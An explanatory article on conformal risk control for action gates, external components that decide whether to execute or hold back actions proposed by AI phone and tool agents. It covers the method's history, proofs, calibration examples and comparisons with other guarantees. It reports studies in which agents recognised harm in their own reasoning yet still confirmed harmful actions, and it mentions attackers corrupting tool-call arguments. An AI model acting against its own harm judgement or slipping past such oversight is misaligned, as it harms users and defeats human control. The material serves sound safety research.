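# Conformal risk control for gating the actions of AI agents

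## What an action gate does and where the conformal version came from

Conformal risk control (CRC) is a statistical method that uses labelled past cases to set a decision threshold, so that the expected loss on the next case stays within a limit the user chooses. In 2026 several research groups applied it to AI agents, programs in which a language model operates a phone, a browser or software tools on someone's behalf. They used CRC to set the threshold for an action gate, a component outside the agent that decides whether to execute each action the agent proposes. The loss is the harm done by actions the gate lets through.

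A user can ignore a wrong sentence in a chat window, but an agent's wrong action has direct effects. Feng, Du and colleagues (2026) built an action gate for phone agents. Their paper, *CORA*, lists mistakes such as unintended money transfers, accidental grants of access to contacts or location, and the disclosure of private messages or photos.

### One tap on a phone

Suppose a user asks a phone agent to check whether a friend has paid her share of a dinner bill. The agent opens the banking app and, because it misreads a button or a message on the screen misleads it, proposes to tap "Confirm transfer". Without a gate, the tap would go through and send the money. A gate first passes the proposal to a risk estimator, the model or rule that gives each proposed action a risk score, here between 0 and 1, with higher scores meaning more risk. The estimator receives the user's request, the current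 screen, the recent history and the exact tap proposed. The gate then compares the score with its threshold (τ), the highest risk score at which it still executes an action. If the score is 0.83 and τ is 0.60, the gate abstains, which means it holds the tap back and hands it to a person, a safer default or a second check.

On the same screen, a tap on "Cancel" might score 0.05, and the gate would execute it without involving a person. Feng and colleagues score the specific action because an estimator that used only the screen as input would give both taps the same score.

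Methods differ in what happens after the gate abstains. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) stops the agent and passes control to a human or to a sandbox, a closed environment without outside effects. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) also lets the agent search again for information or call a safer tool. In all these designs, the bound covers only the gate's own decisions. If a person reviews the transfer and wrongly approves it, the bound does not cover the resulting harm.

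*SEAM* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that an agent can check itself, which would be simpler than adding a separate gate. In tests that paired harmful tasks with similar harmless ones, agents that reasoned before answering gave the verdict "stop" on 90–97% of the harmful tasks and 9–15% of the harmless ones. Yet agents that recognised the harm, often in their own written reasoning, still went on to confirm the action. At the moment of commitment, agents answered "stop" less often, in 29–45% of harmful tasks when the decisive fact was on the current screen and in only 2–14% when they had read it several screens earlier. The gap between verdict and conduct is a reason to use a separate component whose verdict is binding. That component will also miss earlier facts if its estimator sees only the current screen.

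### Two errors and one threshold

A gate can execute a harmful action, usually called executed harm, or hold back a harmless one, usually called needless interruption. Some threshold would avoid both errors if every harmful action scored above every harmless one, but real scores overlap. For example, a harmful tap on a bland screen scores low, while an ordinary rent payment scores high. Raising the threshold τ only adds actions to the executed set, so it can increase executed harm and reduce needless interruptions, but never the reverse.

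Invented numbers make the trade visible. Take 1,000 proposed actions, of which 20 are harmful.

| Threshold τ | Harmful actions executed | Harmless actions held back | Share of all actions executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 2 | 240 | 74.2% |
| 0.60 | 8 | 70 | 91.8% |
| 0.90 | 16 | 10 | 98.6% |

The last column is the execution rate, which some papers call coverage. The executed-harm rate is the share of all proposed actions that are both harmful and executed, so at τ = 0.60 it is 8 in 1,000, or 0.8%. The harm rate among executed actions is the same 8 divided by the 918 actions that were executed, or about 0.9%. The two rates are close here because the gate executes nearly all actions, but they differ by a larger factor when it holds back many.

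The risk budget (α) is the largest expected loss the user accepts, so a user who accepts an executed-harm rate of at most 1% sets α to 0.01. On these counts, a τ of 0.60 fits the budget but a τ of 0.90 does not. In use, nobody knows in advance which proposals are harmful, so CRC chooses a threshold using a calibration set, a collection of cases that were not used to train the risk estimator. Each case has a harm label that records whether executing the action was judged harmful (1) or not (0). It tests thresholds on this set and picks the most permissive one whose average loss, after a small upward correction for the limited number of cases, stays within α.

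Drawing conclusions about a new case from old ones relies on exchangeability, the assumption that the calibration cases and the new case were equally likely to come in any order. Shafer and Vovk (2007), in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, explain it with a bag of tiles. Someone writes each observed value on a tile, puts the tiles in the bag and shakes it. If the bag holds 4, 3, 4, 7 and 7, the 30 possible orders are equally likely, and the chance that the last value was a 4 is two in five, because any of the five tiles could equally have been last. In the same way, an exchangeable new action is a random draw from a bag that holds it and the calibration cases, so the average over the bag is informative about the new action.

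Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than independence, but it can still fail for agents that use phones and software tools. It fails, for example, when a bank redesigns its app or an attacker writes a kind of message that no calibration case contains. Actions within one episode (a complete run of an agent on a task) also depend on one another, because each tap determines the next screen, so *CASEL* (2026) takes only one action record from each episode.

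### Safeguards without a stated bound

One alternative to a calibrated gate is a heuristic guardrail, whose rule or threshold someone sets by judgement or tuning, with no stated bound on the error rate. Feng and colleagues name three kinds. A self-check prompt tells the agent to review its own action before acting. A hand-written rule responds to a fixed feature, for instance by stopping every payment. A model critic is a second model that judges whether the proposed action is safe. Another family of defences, which includes a system called CaMeL, enforces security through rules on how information may flow between an agent's actions.

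Conformal gates differ from other gates more in how the threshold is set than in the model they use. A critic that outputs a number can serve as the risk estimator of a conformal gate. Labelled cases and a risk budget then determine the cut-off, whereas a developer would otherwise pick a value such as 0.5 because it looked sensible.

### From the reject option to conformal prediction

Machines that may decline to answer are much older than language models. Chow (1957) looked for the best character-recognition system by weighting errors, rejections and correct readings separately. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes an optimum rejection rule and a general relation between the probabilities of error and rejection. The table above shows the same trade-off for taps instead of characters.

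The field that grew from this work is called selective prediction, or machine learning with a reject option. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for declining to predict. In ambiguity rejection, the model has not captured the true relation in some region of its inputs, and more training data may not help. In novelty rejection, the case is too unlike anything in the training data. A phone agent faces ambiguity when the screen doesn't show what a button does, and novelty when it encounters an app absent from the estimator's training data. Novelty is harder for a calibrated gate to handle, because an unfamiliar app probably also violates exchangeability.

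Later work attached guarantees to the reject option. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Geifman and El-Yaniv let the user set a desired risk for an image classifier and returned a version that met it with high confidence. *Learn then Test* (2021) bounds the error rate among the cases that the classifier chooses to answer. Angelopoulos and Bates cover the same error rate in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), with the example of a medical model that gives a diagnosis only when it will be 95% accurate and otherwise answers "I don't know". For a gate, the equivalent is the harm rate among executed actions. Angelopoulos and Bates note the difficulty that such rates can rise or fall as the cut-off loosens. For example, loosening a gate so that it admits fifty more harmless actions lowers the harm rate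 among executed actions without preventing any harm.

Conformal prediction originated separately. Vladimir Vovk studied random sequences under Andrey Kolmogorov in Moscow, and between 1996 and 1999 he developed the framework with Alexander Gammerman, Craig Saunders and Vladimir Vapnik. It produces a set of possible answers, rather than a single one, that contains the true answer with a probability the user chooses, such as 90%. In 2002 Harris Papadopoulos, Kostas Proedrou and colleagues developed the split version, which fits the model once on one part of the data and calibrates on the rest. The action gates of 2026 use the same division. Glenn Shafer coined the name "conformal predictor" in December 2003.

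The method is attractive because it assumes little about the underlying model. Shafer and Vovk explain that when the data are exchangeable, the stated confidence holds for any distribution and any measure of how unusual a case looks. A bad measure makes the prediction sets too large to be useful.

### Robots that ask for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) brought conformal prediction to robots that act on a language model's plans. In its main example, a kitchen robot is told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. The language model writes candidate next steps, labelled A to D, and the program adds a fifth option for anything not on the list. The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the probability it gives each letter is that option's score. Conformal prediction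 computes a cut-off from 400 labelled calibration scenarios, and the options that reach it form the prediction set. If the set contains exactly one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

The user sets the success level. If the human help is accurate, the robot's plan can fail only when the right option is missing from the set, so guaranteeing that the set contains the right option at a given rate also guarantees that the robot completes tasks at that rate. In tasks with several steps, each action changes what the robot sees next, which breaks the method's basic assumption. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole sequences and give each sequence the score of its lowest-scoring step.

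In fifty trials of sorting toy food on a table, with a target of 75%, the robot's plans succeeded 76% of the time and it completed 74% of its tasks, compared with 38% without help. It asked for help on 58% of steps, compared with 72% under a simpler rule that the researchers tuned to the same planning success. Across the experiments, the method reduced human help by 10% to 24%. These are real gains over the baseline, but the robot still asked the human at least one question in 92% of the trials, which is a lot of interruption for this task.

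A planner can still meet its target when the language model scores options poorly, but it may ask for help more often. When the kitchen planner was switched to GPT-3.5, which favoured options D and E regardless of their content, it reached 87% against a target of 85%, while its help rate rose from 67% to 86%.

The guarantee holds only if the text given to the model describes the objects correctly, the arm can carry out the plan, and the person answers faithfully. It also treats all wrong choices alike, so putting an egg in the wrong place counts as much as putting a metal bowl in the microwave. Vishwakarma, Mishler and colleagues applied prediction sets to the choice of software tools in *Improving Decision-Making in Open-World Agents with Conformal Prediction and Monty Hall*. They asked the model again with only the options in the set, which raised accuracy by up to 4.6% in relative terms.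 Both methods aim at correct choices, but a gate has to account for harm.

### Conformal risk control and the agent papers of 2026

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2024) extended conformal prediction from limiting how often a set misses the truth to limiting the average of any bounded loss that moves in only one direction as the threshold increases. In one of its examples, the loss is the fraction of a tumour's pixels that an image model misses. With a limit of 10% and 1,000 calibration images, the average loss over 1,000 random splits of the data was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. Some individual splits exceeded 10%, as expected, because the guarantee applies only to the average.

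Executed harm fits this form because the loss is 1 when the gate executes a harmful action and 0 otherwise, and raising τ can only change a loss from 0 to 1. Feng and colleagues applied the method in this form to single actions on a phone. *ToolChain-CRC* instead sets its threshold on whole runs, and *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) gives each role that an argument plays in a tool call its own threshold and budget. Yu and colleagues count all the harm done in an episode before the gate stops it. In their example, an agent reads a private certificate, copies a field into a note and later emails the note outside the organisation. Labels on the individual steps may not reveal this leak. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, work on the agent's behaviour as a whole. They use data from an old policy known to be safe to determine how far a new, untested policy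 may depart from it.

The meaning of a harm budget depends on which units are counted. Feng and colleagues write that setting α to 0.01 ensures that on average "no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful", but their formula averages over all proposed actions, including those that the gate holds back. Suppose a gate executes 100 of 1,000 proposed actions, and 8 of those 100 are harmful. Its executed-harm rate is 8 in 1,000, or 0.8%, which satisfies the formula even though 8% of the actions it executed autonomously were harmful. In episodes of fifty actions, an executed-harm rate of 1% is also compatible with harm in as many as half the episodes.

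## How the threshold is calibrated and what the theorem proves

### The loss and the rule

To calibrate a gate, a developer needs to know what each past case would have cost at each possible threshold. Call the risk score of case i sᵢ and its harm label hᵢ. The loss of that case at threshold τ is

Lᵢ(τ) = hᵢ × 1{sᵢ ≤ τ}.

The last term equals 1 if the gate executes the action at τ and 0 if it abstains. A harmful action's loss therefore changes from 0 to 1 when τ reaches the action's score, and the average loss is the executed-harm rate.

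With n calibration cases, CRC picks the largest τ that satisfies

(L₁(τ) + L₂(τ) + … + Lₙ(τ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The sum counts the harmful calibration actions that the gate would have executed at τ. The added 1 accounts for the new action. Its label is not yet known, so the rule assigns it the largest possible loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the rule for any loss with a known maximum B, with B in place of the added 1. Larger thresholds are more cautious in their version and less cautious here, but the two rules are equivalent.

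The rule lets the gate execute at most (n + 1)α − 1 harmful actions in a calibration set of n cases. With a budget of α = 0.01 and 999 cases, the limit is 9, because (9 + 1)/1,000 is exactly 0.01. With 99 cases, the limit is zero. With 98 cases, no threshold qualifies, because even executing nothing gives 1/99, or about 0.0101, which is over the budget.

The smallest budget that n cases can support is 1/(n + 1). A budget of 0.1% needs at least 999 labelled cases, and a budget of 0.01% needs at least 9,999. If the budget is smaller than that minimum, Yu and colleagues report the criterion as infeasible. A developer can still stop every action, which is known to cause no executed harm, but that choice doesn't use the calibration data.

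### A calibration by hand

Here are nine invented calibration cases, sorted by score, with a budget of α = 0.25. The rule allows (10 × 0.25) − 1 = 1.5 executed harms, so at most one.

| Risk score | Harm label | Harms executed if τ equals this score | Corrected average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.31 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.44 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
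| 0.58 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.67 | 1 | 2 | 0.30 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 2 | 0.30 |
| 0.91 | 1 | 3 | 0.40 |

The largest score with a value of at most 0.25 in the last column is 0.58, so τ = 0.58. At that threshold, the gate would have executed six of the nine actions, one of them harmful. The correction rules out τ = 0.67, where the plain average is 2/9, or about 0.22, which is within the limit, but the corrected average is 0.30.

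Feng and colleagues run the same scan over the distinct scores in their calibration set. The count of executed harms changes only at those scores, so a single pass finds the threshold without optimisation.

Yu and colleagues prove their bound for a scorer, a definition of harm and a list of candidate thresholds that are fixed before calibration, so that calibration chooses only the threshold. If a developer instead calibrates ten risk estimators on the same cases and keeps the one whose gate executes the most actions, the theorem no longer covers that estimator, because it may have come out ahead by chance on those cases.

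### Why the expected loss stays within the budget

Yu and colleagues prove that if the n calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, the expected loss of the new case at the chosen threshold is at most α. Their proof works by leaving out one case at a time. They assume a finite list of candidate thresholds that includes a stop-all value, at which the gate executes nothing.

Suppose all n + 1 labels are known, including the new case's. For each case i, let tᵢ be the threshold the rule gives when applied to the other n cases. In ordinary calibration, the developer leaves out only the new case, so the deployed threshold is tₙ₊₁. The other thresholds are used only in the proof.

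The rule ensures that the losses of the n remaining cases at tᵢ add up to at most (n + 1)α − 1. Case i's loss is at most 1, so the total over all n + 1 cases at tᵢ is at most (n + 1)α.

Next, let t′ be the largest candidate threshold at which the total over all n + 1 cases is at most (n + 1)α. The previous step showed that every tᵢ meets this condition, so none is larger than t′.

Monotonicity enters at this point. The loss of a case can only stay the same or rise as the threshold rises, so the loss of case i at tᵢ is no larger than its loss at t′. Adding up over the cases gives

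L₁(t₁) + … + Lₙ₊₁(tₙ₊₁) ≤ L₁(t′) + … + Lₙ₊₁(t′) ≤ (n + 1)α.

Each term on the left is the loss of one case at a threshold determined by the other n cases. Because the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally probable, all n + 1 terms have the same expected value. Their sum is at most (n + 1)α, so each has an expected value of at most α. The theorem bounds the expected value of the last term, which is the loss of the new action at the deployed threshold.

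Angelopoulos and colleagues reach the same result using only t′, with an argument similar to the bag of tiles example. The threshold t′ depends on which cases are in the bag and not on their order. Given the contents of the bag, the new case is a random draw from it, so its expected loss at t′ is the average over the bag, which is at most α. The deployed threshold is never above t′, so the expected loss at the deployed threshold is no larger.

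If no two scores are equal, the bound on executed harm can be proved by counting. Let K be (n + 1)α rounded down to a whole number. The gate executes a harmful new action only if that action is among the K lowest-scoring harmful actions in all n + 1 cases. There are at most K such actions, and the new case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so the chance that the gate executes a harmful new action is at most K/(n + 1). In the example worked by hand, K is 2, and the chance that the gate executes a harmful tenth action is at most 20%.

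### A shorter derivation and the step it skips

The appendix to *CORA*, the phone-agent paper by Feng and colleagues, gives a shorter argument. It starts from the fact that the average loss of all n + 1 cases at the deployed threshold is at most α. It then appeals to exchangeability to equate the new case's expected loss with the expected value of that average.

This equation is false because the deployed threshold depends on the n calibration cases but not on the new case. Swapping the new case with a calibration case would change the threshold, so the n + 1 cases are no longer interchangeable once the threshold is set.

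To see the difference, suppose there are two harmful cases, with scores of 0.3 and 0.7, and each is equally likely to be the calibration case. The budget is 0.5 and the candidate thresholds are 0.1 apart. With one calibration case (n = 1), the rule allows no executed harm in calibration.

If the calibration case scores 0.7, the threshold is 0.6 and the gate executes the new action, which scores 0.3. If the calibration case scores 0.3, the threshold is 0.2 and the gate holds the new action back. The expected loss of the new case is therefore 0.5, which equals the budget. The calibration case has a loss of 0 both times, so the expected average over the two cases is 0.25, which the short derivation equates with the new case's expected loss of 0.5.

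The short derivation has a gap, but its conclusion is still correct for *CORA*'s loss because the longer proof covers that loss. The short derivation never uses monotonicity, so if it were valid, it would also prove the bound for losses that rise and fall with the threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues show by counterexample that the bound can fail for such losses.

A small version of the counterexample has nine calibration cases, a budget of 0.2 and 500 candidate settings. Each case's loss at each setting is 0 or 1, decided by an independent fair coin toss. A setting passes if at most one of its nine losses is 1, which happens about 2% of the time, so some of the 500 settings will almost certainly pass by luck. The new case's loss at the chosen setting is still a coin toss, so the expected loss is about 50%.

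*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) splits the proof into two parts. The first part, on stability, compares two average losses over the n + 1 cases. For the first average, the loss on each case is measured at a threshold computed from the other n cases. For the second, every loss is measured at a single reference threshold computed from all n + 1 cases. The method is β-stable if the first average exceeds the second by at most β in expectation.

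The second part uses exchangeability to derive a bound on the expected loss for the new case from stability. This works for any method that ignores the order of the data, as long as the reference threshold keeps the expected loss at most α − β. Monotonicity is needed only in the first part, where it makes β equal to 0.

The guarantee can be much weaker if the loss is not monotone in the threshold. Angelopoulos gives a bound for arbitrary losses between 0 and 1 on a grid of thresholds, assuming independent cases and at least one setting that is always safe. For 999 cases and 101 thresholds, his formula allows the expected loss to exceed α by about 7.5 percentage points, which is too loose to be useful when α is 1%.

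This affects action gates because one natural target, the harm rate among executed actions, can fall as well as rise when the threshold goes up. For such losses, Angelopoulos and colleagues replace each loss with its worst value over all stricter thresholds and then run CRC. This is valid but more conservative than necessary unless the loss was already nearly monotone. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this method with two others. The first estimates β, which can be small when the loss is smooth and the sample is large. The second adds a correction that holds across a finite grid of thresholds at once, which requires no stability assumption but is typically larger.

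### Tied scores

The rule selects the largest threshold that passes, but there may not be one. In the example worked by hand, every τ below 0.67 passes and 0.67 fails. If τ can be any number between 0 and 1, the least upper bound, or supremum, of the passing values is 0.67, which is not one of them. Feng and colleagues write their rule with a supremum, and their gate executes any action whose score is at most τ.

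This causes no problem when scores are finely graded, because a new action will almost never score exactly 0.67, but it can when many actions have the same score. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the risk estimator gives every action a score of 0.5, a fifth of the actions are harmful and the budget is 5%. Any threshold below 0.5 passes because the gate executes nothing. At 0.5 the gate executes everything, so the threshold fails if the calibration set is reasonably large. The supremum of the passing thresholds is still 0.5, so the gate would use that threshold and execute every action, giving an executed-harm rate of 20%.

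Less extreme ties are common. A model critic that rates risk from one to five produces them constantly.

Taking the maximum over a list of candidates solves this problem, because the maximum is then always one of the values that passed. Yu and colleagues therefore use a finite grid that includes a stop-all value. Angelopoulos and colleagues avoid the problem with a continuity condition on the loss, which fits a gate that executes only actions that score strictly below τ.

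*CORA*'s formula therefore needs an amendment for tied scores. The практical procedure that *CORA* describes does not have this fault, because it scans the scores in the calibration set and returns a threshold that passed the test. It needs the stop-all option only when the lowest score fails the test.

### How much of the budget the rule uses

The theorem only caps the expected loss, so a gate that never executed anything would also satisfy it. Angelopoulos and colleagues also prove that, for a loss with a maximum of 1, the expected loss is at least α − 2/(n + 1) if the cases are independent and no single threshold value has a positive chance of being the point where a loss jumps. With 999 cases and a budget of 1%, the expected loss is then between 0.8% and 1%. They also show that the 2 cannot be made smaller for losses in general, though in ordinary conformal prediction, where the loss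 is 0 or 1, the gap is only 1/(n + 1).

By the counting argument, a gate's expected executed-harm rate is exactly K/(n + 1) if the candidate thresholds are finely spaced, there are no ties and there are enough harmful cases. For n = 999, the rate is 10/1,000, which uses the whole 1% budget. For n = 150, (n + 1)α is 1.51, so K is 1 and the expected rate is 1/151, or 0.66%, which leaves about a third of the budget unused. Labelling another 49 cases raises n to 199, K to 2 and the expected rate to 1%. Calibration sets of 99 or 299 cases also use the whole budget.

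The lower limit applies only when the budget constrains the gate. If 0.5% of proposed actions are harmful and the budget is 1%, a well-calibrated gate will usually execute every action. Its executed-harm rate is then 0.5%, and no threshold could raise it.

Experiments on other tasks agree with the theory. Angelopoulos and colleagues averaged the loss over 1,000 random splits of each task's data. For labelling objects in photographs, with 4,000 calibration cases, the average loss was 9.96% against a budget of 10%. It was 4.99% against 5% for hierarchical image classification with 30,000 cases, and 29.96% against 30% for question answering with 2,500 cases.

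### How far one calibration can miss

The expected value in the theorem averages over both the new action and the calibration set. A developer who installs a gate draws one calibration set and applies the resulting threshold to every later action. The true executed-harm rate at that threshold may be above or below α.

A binomial calculation shows how likely the true executed-harm rate is to exceed the budget by a given amount. It assumes independent cases, finely graded scores and harmful actions common enough for the rates in question to be possible. Suppose the budget is 1%, there are 999 calibration cases, and the true executed-harm rate at some threshold is 2%. The rule chooses a higher threshold only if at most 9 of the cases are harmful and score at or below this one. Each case has a 2% chance of meeting both conditions, so about 20 are expected, and the probability of 9 or fewer is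 0.5%. The table below gives the same probability for other rates and sample sizes, with the budget at 1% throughout.

| Calibration cases | Executed harms allowed | Chance that the true rate exceeds 1% | Exceeds 1.5% | Exceeds 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0 | 37% | 22% | 14% |
| 999 | 9 | 46% | 7% | 0.5% |
| 9,999 | 99 | 49% | below 0.01% | below 0.01% |

Nearly half of all calibrations with 999 cases produce a gate that exceeds its budget. As the number of cases grows, that share rises slowly towards one half, while the size of the excess shrinks. With 9,999 cases, the true rate may well be 1.1%, but it will hardly ever be 1.5%.

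A worse failure can occur when the calibration set is small. If 2% of proposed actions are harmful, about 14% of calibration sets with 99 cases contain no harmful action. The rule then chooses the most permissive threshold and the gate executes every action, so the harm rate is 2%, twice the budget. The theorem still holds because the other 86% of calibration sets lead to stricter gates, which brings the average harm rate across all sets down to 0.87%. That lower average doesn't reduce the risk for a user whose gate executes everything.

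Yu and colleagues also caution that their bound allows individual batches in deployment to exceed the budget. The theorem does bound the expected average loss over a batch of future cases, because it bounds the expected loss on each one. But every case in the batch uses the same threshold, so if calibration happened to set it too loosely, a larger batch won't correct the error.

### Guarantees for the threshold in use

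In *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021) give a different kind of guarantee, one that applies to a single calibration. Besides the budget α, the user chooses a second number, δ, which limits the probability of drawing a misleading calibration set. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the true risk of the chosen threshold is at most α. They suggest 10% as a typical δ.

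For each threshold, the method computes an upper confidence bound, a number that lies above the true risk with probability at least 1 − δ. It then selects the most permissive threshold for which the bound is below α at that threshold and at every stricter one.

Because the risk is monotone in the threshold, the confidence bound only has to hold at the threshold where the true risk equals α. It doesn't have to hold at all thresholds simultaneously, even though the data pick the threshold. The method can go past the point where the true risk equals α only if the bound there fell below the true risk, which has a probability of at most δ.

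The choice of confidence bound matters a lot when harms are rare. The simplest bound that Bates and colleagues discuss, from Hoeffding's inequality, adds a margin of √(ln(1/δ)/2n) to the observed average. With 999 cases and δ = 10%, the margin is 3.4 percentage points, so no threshold can meet a 1% budget with this bound, even if the data contain no executed harm.

Bates and colleagues present that bound only for illustration. For losses that are always 0 or 1, such as executed harm, they recommend always using the exact binomial bound. It accepts a threshold if, at a true harm rate of α, the probability of seeing no more harms than were observed is below δ. With the same 999 cases, it allows at most 5 executed harms, while CRC allows 9.

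*Learn then Test* uses hypothesis testing to find safe thresholds, and it doesn't need a monotone loss. For each candidate threshold, the null hypothesis is that the true risk exceeds α. The method uses the calibration data to compute a p-value, which measures how unlikely such a low observed loss would be if the hypothesis were true. Rejecting the hypothesis certifies the threshold as safe. A multiple-testing procedure keeps the probability of certifying any unsafe threshold at or below δ.

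The Bonferroni correction is the simplest such procedure. It divides δ by the number of candidate thresholds, so with 100 candidates and δ = 10%, a threshold passes only if its p-value is 0.1% or less. With 999 cases and a budget of 1%, that allows at most one executed harm.

Fixed sequence testing avoids this loss. The developer orders the thresholds in advance (for a gate, from strictest to most permissive), tests each at the full δ, and stops at the first one that fails. An unsafe threshold can be certified only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. For executed harm with exact binomial p-values, this again allows 5 harms.

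The next table compares the methods for a budget of 1%. The last column shows the smallest calibration set that could let a threshold other than stop-all qualify.

| Method | Executed harms allowed in 999 cases | Smallest calibration set |
|---|---|---|
| CRC, bound in expectation | 9 | 99 |
| Exact binomial bound, δ = 10% | 5 | 230 |
| Exact binomial bound, δ = 5% | 4 | 299 |
| Bonferroni over 100 thresholds, δ = 10% | 1 | 688 |
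| Simple Hoeffding bound, δ = 10% | no threshold qualifies | 11,513 |

*Learn then Test* is more complex, but it returns every threshold it certifies, and the user may pick any of them, even by comparing their performance on the data used to certify them. It can also handle several risks at once, or a gate with more than one adjustable setting. If no candidate passes, it returns no threshold.

Angelopoulos and colleagues argue that bounding the loss in expectation is more efficient. As the calibration set grows, the expected loss under CRC approaches the budget at a rate of 1/n, while methods with a high-probability guarantee approach it at 1/√n. In a test on gut polyp segmentation with 25 to 300 calibration images, CRC came 50% closer to the target than risk-controlling prediction sets with δ set to 50%. They add that a guarantee with one parameter is easier to explain to non-statisticians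 than one with two. CRC also needs only exchangeable cases, whereas both alternatives assume independent draws from one distribution.

These advantages matter less for an action gate than in image analysis. A company that calibrates thousands of separate gates and cares about total harm can reasonably rely on the average, but someone who calibrates a single gate to control actions on a bank account has more use for a statement about that gate. For executed harm, the exact binomial method is only moderately stricter, because it scans the same sorted list but allows fewer harms. Stopping at 5 harms instead of 9 is equivalent to running CRC with a budget of 0.6%.

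The guarantees in Feng et al. and Yu et al. both hold in expectation, so even when every assumption is met, up to about half of the gates calibrated by either method could have a true rate above the stated budget.

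## What the risk estimator must do and need not do

The proof of the bound does not depend on how good the risk score is. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states the theorem with conditions only on the cases and the loss, and all of them can hold even when the score is unrelated to harm.

### A bound for any fixed score

Suppose an estimator ignores the action and returns a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose also that 4% of proposed actions are harmful and the budget is 1%. At threshold τ the gate executes a share τ of the harmful actions, so the executed-harm rate is 4% × τ, and with a large calibration set CRC sets τ near 0.25. The gate stays within its budget by executing only a quarter of all actions, whether harmful or harmless. Of the executed actions, 4% are still harmful, the same share as with no gate.

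Feng and colleagues are therefore right that the bound holds "regardless of the model's raw calibration quality". This is valuable because nobody can prove how well a neural network judges a phone screen. But the predictive skill has to come from outside the conformal method. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) describes conformal prediction as a way to use a predictor that already works, rather than as a new attempt at the prediction problem.

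The risk estimator can be crude. Yu and colleagues add up hand-chosen weights. Every action starts at 0.05, sending data outside adds 0.25, and a traceable path from a private source to that action adds 0.52. With the smaller weights included, an outgoing action with no private data behind it scores 0.37, and one that carries data from an earlier private read scores 0.99. The theorem holds even though a score of 0.99 does not mean a 99% chance of harm.

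The score may also vary from one call to the next, as when a language model samples its answers. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) proves, for prediction sets, that the guarantee still holds when scores are random if the noise has the same distribution for calibration cases and new ones. A developer who averages five answers per case in calibration but samples only one in operation has changed the estimator.

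The theorem requires the developer to fix the estimator before calibration and keep the calibration cases out of its training. Suppose instead that an estimator has memorised the calibration set and gives its harmful actions a score of 1 and every other action a score of 0. No threshold below 1 would execute any of the harmful calibration actions, so CRC picks one just below 1. A new harmful action scores 0, so the gate executes it. The executed-harm rate is 4%, four times the budget. The calibration cases and the new case are no longer exchangeable, because the estimator scores memorised cases differently from new ones.

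Milder leaks are easier to overlook. The training data may contain a near-copy of a calibration episode, or a developer may read the harmful actions that the gate allowed during calibration and reword the critic's prompt to catch them. Feng and colleagues guard against near-copies by keeping all episodes that share a task template and starting configuration on the same side of the split. A developer can recalibrate an improved estimator on the old calibration set only if nothing in that set guided the improvement.

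### What a poor score costs

If a share p of proposed actions is harmful, the executed-harm rate is p times the share of harmful actions that the gate executes. To keep this rate within α, the gate must hold back at least 1 − α/p of the harmful actions, whichever estimator it uses. With α = 1%, that is 75% for p = 4% and 95% for p = 20%.

Estimators differ in how many harmless actions the gate must hold back to reach that 75%. The table compares the random estimator with two invented ones, which have false-alarm rates of 3% and 40%, on 10,000 proposed actions, of which 400 are harmful.

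| Estimator | Harmful actions held back | Harmless actions held back | Execution rate | Share of interruptions that stop a harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good (3% false alarms) | 300 | 288 | 94.1% | 51% |
| Weak (40% false alarms) | 300 | 3,840 | 58.6% | 7% |
| Random (75% false alarms) | 300 | 7,200 | 25.0% | 4% |

All three gates execute 100 harmful actions and meet the same bound. But with the weak estimator, a person would see about thirteen harmless requests for every harmful one, and may well start approving requests without reading them.

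*Beyond Aggregate Risk* tested the same calibration step on several scores, with a 2% risk budget. It used logged tool calls in which an attacker had tried to change an argument, such as a payment account, without leaving the exact text in view. For every score, at most 0.06% of the arguments in the protected role were both corrupted and allowed. The gate also blocked or altered between 38% and 84% of harmless arguments, depending on the score.

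The AUC, a common measure of a score's quality, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking. In these tests, it was a poor guide to how often the gate intervened on harmless arguments. The score with an AUC of 0.39 led to interventions on 84% of them, and one with an AUC of 0.74 still led to interventions on 77%. Another, with an AUC of 0.76, reduced the rate to 38%, but it relied on a comparison with a clean run of the same task, which would not be available in deployment. In a separate test with GPT-4o as the agent, scores with overall AUCs of 0.71 and 0.93 produced almost equal intervention rates, 26.1% and 25.0%.

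The AUC averages over all possible cut-offs, but a gate uses only one. For example, two invented estimators, A and B, both have an AUC of 0.8. Estimator A scores 80% of harmful actions above every harmless one and the other 20% below every harmless one. Estimator B scores all harmful actions above 80% of the harmless ones but below the remaining 20%. If the gate must stop 75% of harmful actions, it stops no harmless actions with A and 20% of them with B. If the user tightens the budget from 1% to 0.4%, the gate must stop 90% of harmful actions. It then stops every harmless action with A, but still only 20% with B. A developer should therefore compare estimators by their false-alarm rate at the catch rate needed to meet the budget.

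The corruption rates of at most 0.06% are also far below the 2% budget, so the gates intervened more than the budget required. Tied scores are one possible cause, because if executing all the actions with the same score would exceed the budget, the gate must hold back all of them.

### Ranking and calibrated probability

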